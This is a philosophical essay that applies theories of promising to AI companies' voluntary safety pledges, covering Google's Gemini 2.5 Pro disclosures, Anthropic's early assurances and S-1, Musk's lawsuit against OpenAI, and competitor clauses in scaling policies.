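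The British government was vaguer about legislation. Computer Weekly asked the responsible department when it would push for mandatory rules, and the department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" (*AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*). The government accepted these new pledges a month after Politico reported that three of four major developers had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute the access to unreleased models that they had agreed to at the previous summit, in 2023.

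### Promising as a practice

On the practice account, Nora has to drive Tom because promising is a valuable social practice and she has made use of it. David Hume gave an early version. He thought promises made no sense outside society, and that two people who had never lived in one could not make a promise to each other even if they could read each other's minds. People in society soon notice that everyone gains when they can rely on each other's word. Each person then keeps his promises out of self-interest, confident that the others will keep theirs. People come to feel that breaking a promise is morally wrong only later, with help from education and politicians.

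John Rawls explained in 1955 how a practice can make a new kind of action possible. Some rules only summarize experience, such as the advice to write short sentences, and people could write before anyone thought of it. Other rules create the action itself. Hitting a ball over a fence is a home run only because of the rules of baseball. Such rules are now called constitutive, and Rawls thinks promising depends on one. Roughly, the rule is that anyone who says "I promise" in the right circumstances must do what he promised, unless an accepted excuse applies.

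A rule of this kind does not by itself give anyone a moral reason to follow it, since people can invent a game with any rules they like. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls finds the reason in his principle of fairness. The principle requires people to do their part in an institution if two conditions hold:

1. The institution is just.
2. They have voluntarily accepted its benefits or used the opportunities it offers.

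Nora meets both conditions. Promising is a fair practice among her colleagues, and she took advantage of it when she wanted Tom to count on her, so staying at home would be free-riding.

Rawls adds that a promise must be voluntary. An AI company might object that it signed out of fear of regulation. But the White House announced that it would seek new laws anyway, so signing did not remove the threat.

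### Whether corporate pledging has its own rules

If promises depend on the rules of a practice, it matters which practice a company joins when it makes a public pledge. Voters seem to judge politicians' pledges by looser rules than Tom applies to Nora. If a party promises a tax cut and then finds that the government has less money than it thought, many voters will accept a good explanation, and those who don't can vote for someone else. Corporate pledges may follow similar rules. A company would then have to take its pledge seriously and explain any change of course, but it could change course for reasons that would not excuse Nora.

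Wildeford points out that companies can abandon voluntary commitments whenever they like, often with no consequences. For example, after protests by its staff in 2018, Google said that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance. It dropped this commitment in early 2025, citing competition and a complicated geopolitical situation.

But when critics accuse companies of breaking their pledges, the companies rarely reply that such pledges are not binding. In 2024 OpenAI insisted that it was keeping its pledge of computing power. Google gave a similar answer in 2025, when critics accused it of breaking the commitments described here. A company that argues about whether it kept its word accepts that it ought to have kept it.

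The White House commitments also look more like promises than election pledges because they have a condition for ending. If the companies could drop the commitments whenever they wanted, they would hardly need to state that the commitments would last until regulations replaced them. In the companies' defence, they wrote only that they "intend" the commitments to remain in effect, which is weaker than undertaking that they will.

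Rawls's condition that the practice be just creates a problem here. Suppose companies really have established a looser practice, in which they win the public's trust by making pledges and are free to drop them when they become expensive. This practice seems unfair to the public, which bears the risk. But if it is unfair, the principle of fairness does not require anyone to follow its rules, so the companies owe nothing under it. Rawls's condition makes sense as a protection for people exploited by an unfair institution, but here it would benefit those who profit from the unfairness. The best reply is that companies that use words like "commit" are relying on the ordinary practice of promising, because people would not trust them otherwise. That practice is fair, so they have to follow its rules.

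The companies meet the condition about benefits. They accepted public praise, and the British government published statements by their executives alongside its announcement. They owed part of this benefit to the other signatories, because an announcement by the whole industry carries more weight than one by a single company. A signatory that does nothing therefore takes advantage of those that keep their commitments.

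### Scoring the signatories

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies that had signed the 2023 commitments to see whether they had kept them. They turned the text into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company limits access to its model weights to the staff who need it, and looked for answers in documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each company on each question and agreed in 76% of the 480 cases. The whole team discussed the rest.

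In the published version, Wang and colleagues report an average score of 52%. OpenAI scored highest with 83% (25 of 30 points). Anthropic got 80%, Google 77% and Apple, in last place, 13%. On the three questions about securing model weights, the average was only 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies got no points.

These scores measure what companies disclose, so they can be misleading about how companies behave. A company got a zero if the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything about their models, and a company with excellent security may have good reasons not to describe it. Some signatories also do little model development, so they have few weights to protect.

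High scores can be misleading too. Most companies got full points for marking AI-generated images and sound, but many of them had no products that generate either. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms makes it harder to detect abuse. The researchers gave credit for steps in the right direction because the commitments were too vaguely worded to settle how much a company had to do. The scores also don't show whether the companies changed anything because of the commitments.

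Even so, a low average is awkward for the practice account. In Hume's version, people keep their promises partly because they trust others to do the same. If most signatories ignored their commitments, this trust would disappear, and eventually so would the practice of pledging. The account would then imply that companies can escape their obligations by breaking them often enough, as long as their competitors do too. Atiyah's version of the reliance account has a similar problem with companies that nobody trusts.

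Defenders of the practice account can reply that a rule survives many violations. Many drivers exceed the speed limit, but it remains the rule because drivers and the police treat speeding as an offence. A practice ends when people stop criticising those who break its rules, and people still criticise AI companies for breaking their pledges. Defenders can also say that the practice that matters is promising in general, which 16 companies cannot destroy. The second reply is stronger, but it depends on treating company pledges as ordinary promises.

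Another advantage of the practice account over the others is that it can explain why a company that has kept its commitments has a complaint against one that has not, even if neither promised the other anything. A low score does not prove that a company is free-riding, however, because the company may have done more than it disclosed. Apple had also signed only five months before the scoring.

### Google and Gemini 2.5 Pro

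On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model it said was ahead of its competitors on common tests. Anyone could use it for free, but Google published nothing about safety testing. The campaign group PauseAI gives a timeline in *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*. On 3 April Google's head of product for Gemini said the release had no model card, a document describing a model and how its developer tested it, because it was "experimental". Google published a card on 16 April, when it released a preview version that was essentially the same model. The card did not mention outside testers. On 28 April Google added that outside testers had been involved, but did not name them.

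Fortune (2025) reported in early April that Google had gone back on its White House commitment, and Transformer, a newsletter about AI, called the release one of the most irresponsible in recent memory. Google told Fortune that it was "inaccurate" to suggest it had reneged, and promised a fuller technical report when the final version came out. It appears to have published one in late June.

On 29 August PauseAI published an open letter signed by 60 British parliamentarians, including the former defence secretary Des Browne. As Nolan (2025) reports in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, they called the delay a failure to honour the Seoul commitments and "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". They asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name the government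 agencies and other outsiders that test its models. Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, and that Britain's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) and other outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5, but Google acknowledged that it had given the institute the model only after the March release.

Google's defence is strongest if one reads the commitments literally. At the White House it agreed to publish reports on "all new significant model public releases within scope", but the companies set no deadline. In Seoul it agreed to assess a model's risks before deploying it, and it said it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro internally before the release. It agreed to consider the results of outside tests only "as appropriate". It also agreed to explain how governments take part in assessing its risks, if they do. PauseAI considers Google in explicit breach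 of this last commitment, because Google did not answer when reporters asked it directly. Google could reply that the commitment calls for a general explanation of its methods, not a list of testers for every model.

The literal reading overlooks the purpose of the reports. The companies had acknowledged that users should understand the abilities and limits of the systems they use, yet for three weeks people used Gemini 2.5 Pro without a report to help them do so. Nothing in the White House text exempts experimental releases, and for its users, a model that anyone can use free of charge is public. Google therefore seems to have broken this commitment, although the delay was short and there is no evidence that it harmed anyone. Google's refusal to say whether the British government had tested the model lasted longer and is harder to excuse, since Google could easily have answered.

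The practice account helps here because custom can settle what a text leaves open. If Nora promises to pick Tom up "on Friday evening", their colleagues' habits may show that she doesn't mean eleven o'clock. Transformer pointed out that Anthropic, OpenAI and even Meta had published such documents alongside their models. If this was the custom, Google was late by the industry's standards.

But customs can weaken, and Google was not the only company to disclose less. Nolan reports that Meta's card for its Llama 4 model was about as thin as Google's, and that OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 because it did not consider it a frontier model. OpenAI had an argument from the text, because the July 2023 commitment covers only models more powerful than the "current industry frontier". If "current" refers to the date of each new release, GPT-4.1 was probably not covered, because OpenAI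 had better models. If it refers to July 2023, GPT-4.1 probably was covered. If enough companies choose the first reading, which lets them disclose less, it may become the custom, and the practice account would then have trouble explaining why they were wrong.

### Whom a breach wrongs

Scanlon objected in 1990 that the practice account misidentifies the victim of a broken promise. If Nora's offence is taking advantage of a shared practice, she wrongs everyone who supports it, and Tom is only one of them. But her duty was supposed to be a directed one, owed to Tom in particular.

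A defender of the practice account could answer that the rules of promising give Tom a special role, since they allow only him to release Nora. But on Rawls's account, her moral reason for following the rules is fairness to everyone who takes part, so it is still unclear why she owes the lift to Tom more than to the others.

The objection is less damaging when a company makes a pledge to the world. The parliamentarians complained of a breach of trust with the public as well as with governments, and it doesn't seem odd that Google should owe both an explanation. The practice account also explains well why Google's competitors had a complaint. It explains less well why the British government, which had asked for the commitments and announced them, seems to have had a stronger complaint than a passer-by.

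Kolodny and Wallace's hybrid theory is meant to solve this problem by combining two obligations. When Nora promises, the practice obliges her not to free-ride on other people's honesty. Tom knows this, which gives him a reason to expect her. Because she has openly given him this expectation, and he wanted it, Scanlon's Principle F also applies to her, and she owes the lift to Tom himself. This avoids the circularity in Scanlon's own account, because Tom's expectation no longer depends on the obligation it creates.

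On the hybrid theory, Google had a duty of fairness to everyone who supports the practice of promising, and it also owed a report to any officials who expected one because of its pledge. The Biden administration clearly wanted this assurance, and the companies meant to give it. It is less clear how far officials expected the companies to keep their word, since the officials were also calling for enforceable laws.

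Passi (2023) argues in *Promising by Normative Assurance* that the hybrid theory fails when the promisee doesn't believe the promisor, as in Scanlon's case of the Profligate Pal. In Passi's example, an artist accepts, but doesn't believe, his unreliable friend Abe's promise to help install his work at an exhibition. Over the next few weeks, Abe becomes so dependable that the artist starts to count on him and doesn't hire anyone else. If Abe then stays away, he surely wrongs the artist in particular. But Principle F does not apply, so under the hybrid theory Abe has only the general duty not to free-ride.

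Passi's solution is that a promisor instead assures the promisee that failing to perform would wrong him. The artist can believe this while doubting that Abe will come. An official can likewise accept a company's commitment without trusting the company, so that the government has grounds for complaint if the company breaks it. This fits the White House's attitude in 2023 better than the idea that officials simply believed the companies. This solution also brings Passi closer to the normative power account, though he still thinks the obligation comes from what the promisor leads the promisee to believe.

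### When the government changes

Joe Biden, Rishi Sunak and Yoon Suk Yeol led the three governments when they announced the commitments, but all three had left office by the time of the parliamentarians' letter. Donald Trump's administration had rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but Wang and colleagues note that the voluntary commitments were never undone. It is not obvious whom Google should have asked if it wanted to be released from its commitments to Washington.

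After Biden left office, he could not have released a company from the commitments. He had accepted them as president, and a former president cannot waive them, just as a retired chief executive cannot cancel a debt owed to his old firm. The power of release most plausibly passes to the new administration. States follow the same rule with treaties and debts, which do not lapse when a government loses an election.

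The new administration does not seem to have released the companies from their commitments by rescinding Biden's order. An executive order instructs federal agencies, and ending it does not tell companies that they may stop publishing safety reports. The administration may not care whether they do, but that does not release them either. If Tom stops mentioning Friday, Nora should ask him whether he still wants the lift before she makes other plans. A company could easily ask the White House whether it still wants the reports, though it might prefer not to draw attention to the answer.

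A government's release also differs from Tom's because Tom gives up only his own lift. If officials accepted the commitments on the public's behalf, a new administration that waived them would be giving up other people's protection. It might have the authority to do so, as governments do when they repeal safety laws, but it would have to answer to the public.

Releasing the companies from the Seoul commitments would be harder. The British and South Korean governments secured them, so if both are promisees, neither can release a company from its obligation to the other. The American government was not one of the two, so a change of president does not affect what Google owes them. The parliamentarians who wrote to Google could not release it, because they were not acting for the British government.

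A company could still argue that its commitments to the Biden administration were part of that administration's programme and ended with it. The White House did present them as part of its programme, and many people would think it natural for a political understanding to end when the politicians leave. But the companies knew in 2023 that there would be a presidential election the following year, and they tied the end of their commitments to new regulations instead. California's frontier AI law covers some of the same subjects, such as the security of model weights, but not bias or the marking of AI-generated images, so it is doubtful that it meets the companies' condition.

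## Assurances to funders: Anthropic's early investors and Musk's suit against OpenAI

Governments gave the AI companies little in return for their commitments in Washington and Seoul. Funders give money, and they usually first ask the people running the company how they will use it. An assurance given in that conversation is more like Nora's offer to Tom than a policy on a website is, because the speaker knows the listener and what he hopes to hear, and can watch him act on it. It is also harder to prove than a published policy, because often nobody writes it down.

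### What Anthropic's early backers understood

Several people who dealt with Anthropic in its first years understood that it would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities (what the best existing systems can do), so that it could study powerful models without speeding up the race to build them.

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, invested in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. A critic of the company reports that Moskovitz sincerely believed Anthropic had an explicit policy of not advancing the frontier. The critic says he read this in a statement by Moskovitz that is no longer online. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, says he discussed the company's plans at length with its chief executive, Dario Amodei, in late October 2022. He concluded that Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for safety research, but would "only release access to second-best models"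 and wait for a rival to move first. Another critic reports that Nishad Singh, an early investor in Anthropic and a former executive of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had the same impression as Moskovitz.

Gwern's account is the best evidence, because he describes his own conversation in his own words. Moskovitz also spoke from experience, but his statement survives only in other people's descriptions, and Singh's impression is known only secondhand. None of these accounts quotes Amodei. Gwern also wrote that everyone else seemed to have the same impression, so theirs may have influenced his memory of the conversation.

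The accounts also differ in content. In Gwern's version, Anthropic could train the most powerful model in the world as long as it was not the first to release such a model. An explicit policy of not advancing the frontier might also rule out training it.

For a while Anthropic's conduct fitted Gwern's version. It trained the first Claude model in spring 2022 and kept it for research. In March 2023 it said it had begun to release Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Claude 2, released that July, was still weaker than OpenAI's GPT-4. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and said it beat competing models on most common tests. People who had heard about the assurance asked what had happened to it, and Gwern decided to disclose his conversation because Moskovitz had already spoken.

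Some Anthropic employees later told a critic that there had never been an explicit commitment, though the company might have been generally trying to stay behind the frontier as a strategic priority at the time. Their reply is plausible and matches what Anthropic published in 2023. The company wrote that it had to make every effort to keep safety research from speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology, but also that too much caution would leave careful developers studying outdated systems. This described a trade-off the company meant to manage, without specifying when it would have to hold a model back.

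The employees' reply doesn't settle the matter, because the dispute is about private conversations and they do not seem to have been present.

### What the speaker meant and the hearer understood

Moskovitz received a promise only if he understood Amodei to be giving him Anthropic's word that it would stay behind the frontier, so that he could hold the company to it, and Amodei meant him to understand this. Expecting Anthropic to stay behind the frontier isn't enough on its own.

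Amodei may have only described a strategy, and his listeners, who badly wanted a commitment, may have mistaken it for one. In that case he promised nothing, but he might still have owed them a correction under Scanlon's principle of due care if he could see that they had misunderstood and were about to spend money because of it. The more listeners made this mistake, the harder it would have been for him to miss it.

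Or Amodei may have meant to commit the company and later changed his mind. In that case Anthropic broke a promise when it released Claude 3, unless the promise had unreported conditions or Anthropic had a special justification.

Another possibility is that he chose words that sounded like a commitment while privately keeping his options open. There is no public evidence that he did, but the theories would treat such a case differently. Scanlon's Principle F requires the speaker to be open about his intentions, so it would classify this as manipulation. A normative power theorist who thinks a promise requires a real intention to bind oneself would also have to say that no promise was made. Most people would say that a speaker can't escape a promise with a secret reservation, any more than Nora could by crossing her fingers behind her back. English courts take the same view of contracts. In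 *Smith v Hughes* (1871), Mr Justice Blackburn said that a man is bound as if he had meant to agree when he behaves so that a reasonable person would think he was agreeing.

By that standard, the question is what a reasonable investor would have understood. Moskovitz could have asked for a term in the investment agreement, and an experienced investor knows that companies change their strategies. But Anthropic's first backers invested partly because the company shared their worries about AI, and people tend not to demand written terms from those they see as allies. Without knowing the words Amodei used, an outsider cannot say which consideration is stronger.

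The reliance account is also hard to apply here because anyone who relied on the assurance must have heard it before investing. Anthropic had already completed its first two funding rounds when Gwern spoke to Amodei, and the public accounts do not give dates for the conversations with Moskovitz or Singh. The investors also did not lose money, since their shares became far more valuable. But if Moskovitz invested to support a developer that would not speed up the race, he may have helped fund what he hoped to prevent. On the reliance account, this is an injury only if the defeat of someone's purposes counts as a loss.

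Whichever account is right, Anthropic could have dealt with the problem easily, because it had few early investors and knew how to reach them. Before launching Claude 3, it could have told them that its approach had changed and asked any who thought they had been promised otherwise to release it from the promise.

### What Musk said OpenAI had promised

Elon Musk's dispute with OpenAI has a much fuller written record. He helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and gave it $38 million, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* puts the figure at about $44 million, given between 2015 and 2017. He left the board in 2018. The following year OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary, which later raised billions of dollars from Microsoft.

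In February 2024 Musk sued OpenAI in a California state court. He alleged that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, his co-founders, had agreed with him that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit working for the benefit of humanity. His claims included breach of contract and promissory estoppel, which protects people who have relied on a promise. He withdrew the suit in June and brought a broader one in federal court in August.

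The statements Musk relied on varied in precision. OpenAI's certificate of incorporation stated that its technology would benefit the public, that it would seek to make the technology open source "when applicable", and that it was not organised for anyone's private gain. The founders' emails came closer to a promise. In September 2017, during an argument about whether to set up a for-profit company, Musk told the others that he would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to staying with the nonprofit. Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure.

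### Promissory estoppel

American courts generally enforce only promises given in exchange for something, and promissory estoppel is the main exception. In *Ricketts v. Scothorn* (1898), a grandfather gave his granddaughter a written promise of $2,000 so that she would not have to work, and she quit her job. He died without paying her, and his executor refused to pay because she had given nothing in return. The Supreme Court of Nebraska made the estate pay because the grandfather's promise had led her to quit.

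California courts ask whether there was a clear promise, whether the recipient relied on it reasonably and foreseeably, and whether that reliance injured the recipient. A vague mission statement is hard to read as a clear promise. OpenAI could pursue almost any strategy and maintain that it benefited the public, and the words "when applicable" let it decide what to publish. The statement about private gain is clearer, but the founders made it in a document that sets up a company and did not address it to a donor.

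Altman's 2017 reply illustrates how context can make vague words more definite. Enthusiasm is an attitude, and people can lose it without breaking their word. But if Tom says he will cancel his taxi only if Nora commits to driving him, and she answers that she would love to, he can reasonably take that as a yes. A court might well find such a reply insufficient, since a person who asks for a firm commitment and gets something softer has reason to ask again.

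Reliance is easier to show. Nobody gives a new charity tens of millions of dollars without believing that it will pursue its stated purpose, and the founders must have foreseen this. The timing is a problem, though, because Musk had given most or all of the money before the exchange of September 2017. His own conduct also raises doubts about how much he was relying on the nonprofit. In early 2018 he proposed to run OpenAI himself, either by merging it into his car company, Tesla, or by owning most of a new for-profit arm, according to IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever rejected the proposal. Musk's defenders can reply that offering to replace a promise does not release the promisor from it. If Tom suggests that he and Nora take the train together and she refuses, he hasn't given up his lift.

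The injury requirement is the oddest part of the test to apply to a donor. Musk did not expect his money back, so in one sense he lost nothing when OpenAI changed, but his money served a purpose he had not chosen, and other charities he might have supported went without it. A court could order a refund, but it would be small compared with the value of the company his donations helped to start.

The reported assurance about the frontier would be less likely than Musk's emails to pass this test, because a court cannot decide whether a promise was clear when no witness has quoted it.

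### From promises to charitable trust

Promissory estoppel did not reach the jury. According to The Next Web, the jurors in the spring 2026 trial would have weighed the merits of two claims, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. Musk also accused Microsoft of aiding the breach.

A charitable trust exists when someone holds property that must be used for a charitable purpose. This doctrine suits a mission statement much better than promissory estoppel does, because a court needs to identify the purpose of the gift, which is commonly as broad as relieving poverty, and not a precise promise to the donor. Musk therefore had to show only that OpenAI had received money for a charitable purpose and then diverted it, not that Altman had promised him anything specific.

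Donors no longer own the money they give to a charity, so the state's attorney general normally enforces the trust, and donors may have no standing to sue. The attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated with OpenAI, and in October 2025 they let it restructure on conditions that included the nonprofit keeping control.

Unjust enrichment concerns gains the defendant should not keep. Fuller and Perdue described a restitution interest of this kind alongside the reliance and expectation interests. It differs from those two because the claimant asks for what the other side obtained at his expense, even if he can't show what he would otherwise have done with it.

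### The verdict of May 2026

On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, nine jurors took under two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to bring the charitable trust claim and a shorter time for unjust enrichment, so he needed to show that the claims arose after August 2021 and August 2022 respectively. The jury found that he had known of OpenAI's restructuring plans as early as 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026).

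The jury was advisory, so the decision belonged to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who adopted its findings. She had earlier refused to end the case over the same time limit because Musk offered a different timeline that would have put his claims within it, the Daily Journal explains. IBTimes UK's *Jury Throws Out Musk's OpenAI Lawsuit in Under Two Hours* reports that Musk testified he had delayed suing because he believed Altman's reassurances over the years.

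Both sides claimed more than the jury had decided, since the jurors never reached the question of whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission. Musk wrote that nobody who had followed the case could doubt that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, told reporters that OpenAI remained a nonprofit organisation driven by its mission, and that the jury had found that Musk's stories were not facts.

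The case was still unfinished in August 2026, according to Mondaq's Chinese-language account, *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*. Musk had asked the judge to enter a separate final judgment on the two claims so that he could appeal at once, but she had not yet decided, and he had not filed an appeal. The remaining claims by Musk and his company xAI mostly concern competition, and one alleges that OpenAI and Microsoft shut rivals out of investment and computing power. OpenAI has brought counterclaims. The judge appointed a mediator in July to try to settle the whole dispute.

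### A lost lawsuit and a broken promise

The court and a moral critic would treat the passing of time differently. The law limits how long people have to sue because memories fade, documents disappear, and people need to plan without worrying about old disputes. These reasons don't cancel a promise, so if OpenAI owed Musk something in 2019, it still owed it in 2024, when he could no longer enforce it.

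But delay can also matter morally. If Tom learns on Monday that Nora has changed her plans for Friday and says nothing all week, she may reasonably think that he no longer minds. Musk's silence after 2021 might likewise have suggested that he accepted the change, but not if Altman was still reassuring him. A promisor who persuades the promisee not to complain can hardly take the silence as consent. The jury found that Musk knew enough to sue, but Altman may still have reassured him about some of what he knew.

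OpenAI also argued that Musk had "unclean hands", a defence that can defeat a claimant who has behaved badly in the same matter. It cited his attempts to hire its employees for a rival business. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that the jury did not reach this defence either. In moral philosophy, G. A. Cohen similarly argued that people can lose the standing to condemn a wrong if they have done the same thing or helped to bring it about, though the act is still wrong and others may condemn it. Even if Musk lacked the standing to complain that OpenAI had turned to profit, another early donor might have it.

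A claimant in court must prove every element of promissory estoppel, but each moral account of promising treats only some of them as essential. A normative power theorist would look for a clear promise and ignore the injury, while Atiyah would look at the reliance and the injury and care less about the exact words. Someone who lost in court because he had suffered no measurable loss might therefore still have been wronged on several of these accounts.

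### What Anthropic told its shareholders

Investors who buy shares on a stock exchange rarely talk to the chief executive. They get a prospectus, a legal document in which the company describes its business and warns of its risks. Anthropic filed one on 26 October 2026, and its shares began trading on 19 November.

The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of responsibly developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove a majority of the board, while the founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to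 overrule the trust. Public shareholders therefore have little power to stop Anthropic from tightening or loosening its safety policies, and Anthropic disclosed this before they bought shares.

Anthropic also warned investors, "We cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose," as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that the company said its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic also said that deciding whether a model is safe enough to release involves judgement calls, which it might get wrong.

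Warnings of this kind are normal. In CBS News's *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies share offerings, says that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. They do this partly because American courts are reluctant to hold a company liable for an optimistic forecast that came with a specific warning to investors.

These warnings concern results, however, and a pledge usually concerns what the company will do. If Nora tells Tom she can't guarantee they will reach the airport in time, he has no complaint if they get stuck in traffic, but he does if she never leaves the house. Similarly, Anthropic's warning that its safety measures might fail doesn't excuse it for abandoning measures it had pledged to maintain.

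Judges have held that a company can't describe a danger as merely possible if it knows the danger has already arrived. One judge compared this to warning a hiking companion about a possible ditch while knowing the Grand Canyon is a foot away. So a developer that had secretly decided to drop a safety policy could not protect itself by writing that its policies "may change".

Besides the warnings, case law may also weaken investors' grounds for relying on safety policies. Hewlett-Packard's shareholders sued after its chief executive resigned in 2010 for breaching the company's ethics code, which he had publicly promoted. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected their claim, partly because it considered the code aspirational. A court might take the same view of a safety policy full of goals, though it would treat a factual statement that a particular safeguard is in place differently.

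Shareholders who bought after reading Anthropic's disclosures would have little basis for a different complaint, that the company led them to expect profit above everything else. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Anthropic told investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue, and that it had recently delayed training a new model by more than a month to protect its weights from theft. OpenAI went further, telling early investors in its for-profit subsidiary that it would be wise to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation". Such warnings leave a company freer to keep a costly safety pledge.

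A company cannot release itself from an old assurance by warning new shareholders in a prospectus not to count on it. The researcher who took a job because of a safety policy, or the early investor who trusted a conversation, did not agree to the prospectus's terms. Yet the law lets only shareholders enforce the balance that Anthropic described on the prospectus's cover. In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, they need a large enough stake to sue a public benefit corporation's directors for failing to strike that balance, and the directors owe no duty to the members of the public who are supposed to benefit.

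## Pledges that depend on rivals and the White House accord of 2026

Anthropic warned investors that safety measures could slow it down relative to competitors. The same fear leads companies to add competitor clauses, which make a pledge depend on what rivals do so that the company doesn't end up holding back alone.

Suppose Nora promises to drive Tom to the airport on Friday if their colleague Priya agrees to collect him on Sunday. Nora cannot get out of driving by talking Priya into refusing. Similarly, in contract law, someone who prevents a condition from being met cannot use its failure as an excuse. By the same reasoning, a company that provoked its rivals into a race could not fairly cite the race to justify dropping a pledge.

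### Three competitor clauses

METR published a model clause in 2023, when it was promoting scaling policies. The clause allowed a company to continue scaling if less careful developers were rushing ahead, but required it to tell its employees, its board and the state that its scaling was no longer safe.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI pledged to first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

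A company that invokes METR's clause has to announce that it is doing something dangerous, while OpenAI's clause requires OpenAI to conclude that the extra danger is small. People who had counted on the safeguards lose them either way, but METR's clause gives them and their government a warning they can act on. It is also harder to abuse, because few chief executives would want to make that announcement without a strong reason.

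Anthropic dropped its unilateral pledge to pause in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the previous version, it had to pause unless a rival was going ahead without safeguards. Anthropic now commits to delay development only if it has a significant lead and considers the risk of catastrophe significant. It also commits to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts.

In a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hobbes thought that if two people make promises to each other and neither performs at once, any reasonable suspicion of the other side cancels the agreement unless some power can enforce it. But the suspicion has to come from something that happened after the agreement, because what did not stop a man from promising should not stop him from performing. By this rule, a company could cite a rival's reckless new release, but not the mere existence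 of ambitious rivals, which it knew about when it made its pledge.

### Two companies that wait for each other

Suppose company A promises to pause if company B pauses, and B makes the same promise to A. There are four possible outcomes.

| | B pauses | B carries on |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | Both keep their promises | A keeps its promise, B breaks its promise |
| A carries on | A breaks its promise, B keeps its promise | Both keep their promises |

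Companies A and B can both keep their promises without pausing, because each has to pause only if the other does. Changing "if" to "unless" doesn't help by itself. If A promises to pause unless B carries on, A still has to pause only if B does.

One solution is to make each promise depend on the other company's signature instead of its conduct. If A and B each promise to pause once the other has signed the same undertaking, both must pause as soon as both have signed. Treaties often work this way. The Paris Agreement on climate change took effect once at least 55 countries, responsible for at least 55% of the world's emissions, had joined it.

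The companies could also agree to start pausing on a fixed date and to resume only after showing that the other had resumed. Each would then have to pause before it knew whether the other would. They could instead add duties that do not depend on their rivals, such as the duty in METR's clause to raise the alarm.

Pledges to match a rival's safeguards have the same weakness, since two companies with no safeguards would both be keeping them. Anthropic's commitment to maintain its ASL-3 protections partly solves this by setting a minimum. Anthropic has also committed to delay if it has a significant lead, but in a close race every company can sincerely believe that it has no such lead. Commitments of this kind would then not require any of them to delay, however dangerous their models were.

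Good wording also won't help much if each company expects the other to cheat. Suppose that pausing together is worth 10 points to each company, racing while the other pauses is worth 6, racing together is worth 0, and pausing alone is worth −5. If company A thinks there is a probability *p* that company B will pause, pausing is worth 10*p* − 5(1 − *p*) to A and racing is worth 6*p*. Pausing is better only if *p* is greater than 5/9, or about 56%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why conditional pledges need inspection. If outsiders can see what B is doing and tell A, A has more reason to expect that it won't be pausing alone.

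### Promises made together

Margaret Gilbert argued in *Is an Agreement an Exchange of Promises?* (1993) that people cannot make an agreement by exchanging promises. If A and B each promise unconditionally to pause, B still has to pause even if A breaks its promise. If each promises to pause only if the other does, both can carry on without breaking their promises. An agreement normally binds both parties from the moment they make it, and if one breaks it, the other may be free to stop complying.

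Her own account begins with two people walking together. If one strides ahead, the other is entitled to call him back, and neither may go home without telling the other. Someone who had decided on his own to go for a walk could change his mind without consulting anyone. Gilbert attributes the difference to the two walkers' joint commitment to walk "as a body", which means acting as far as possible as a single walker would.

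They made it by openly showing each other that they were ready to walk together, and since neither made it alone, neither can end it alone. Each owes the other his part, and the other can demand it or rebuke him for not doing it. Gilbert treats an agreement as a decision that people make together, and a promise as a joint decision that one of them will do something. When Nora offers the lift and Tom says "thanks, that would be great", they have decided together that she will drive him.

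On this account the obligation is not in itself a moral one. Robbers who agree to split their loot owe each other their shares, even though morality requires them to return the money. This avoids the difficulty Zhang raised for the normative power account about promises that it would be wrong to keep. But it also means that two companies could owe each other a duty to conceal dangerous test results, and the account cannot by itself explain why breaking a safety pledge is morally wrong.

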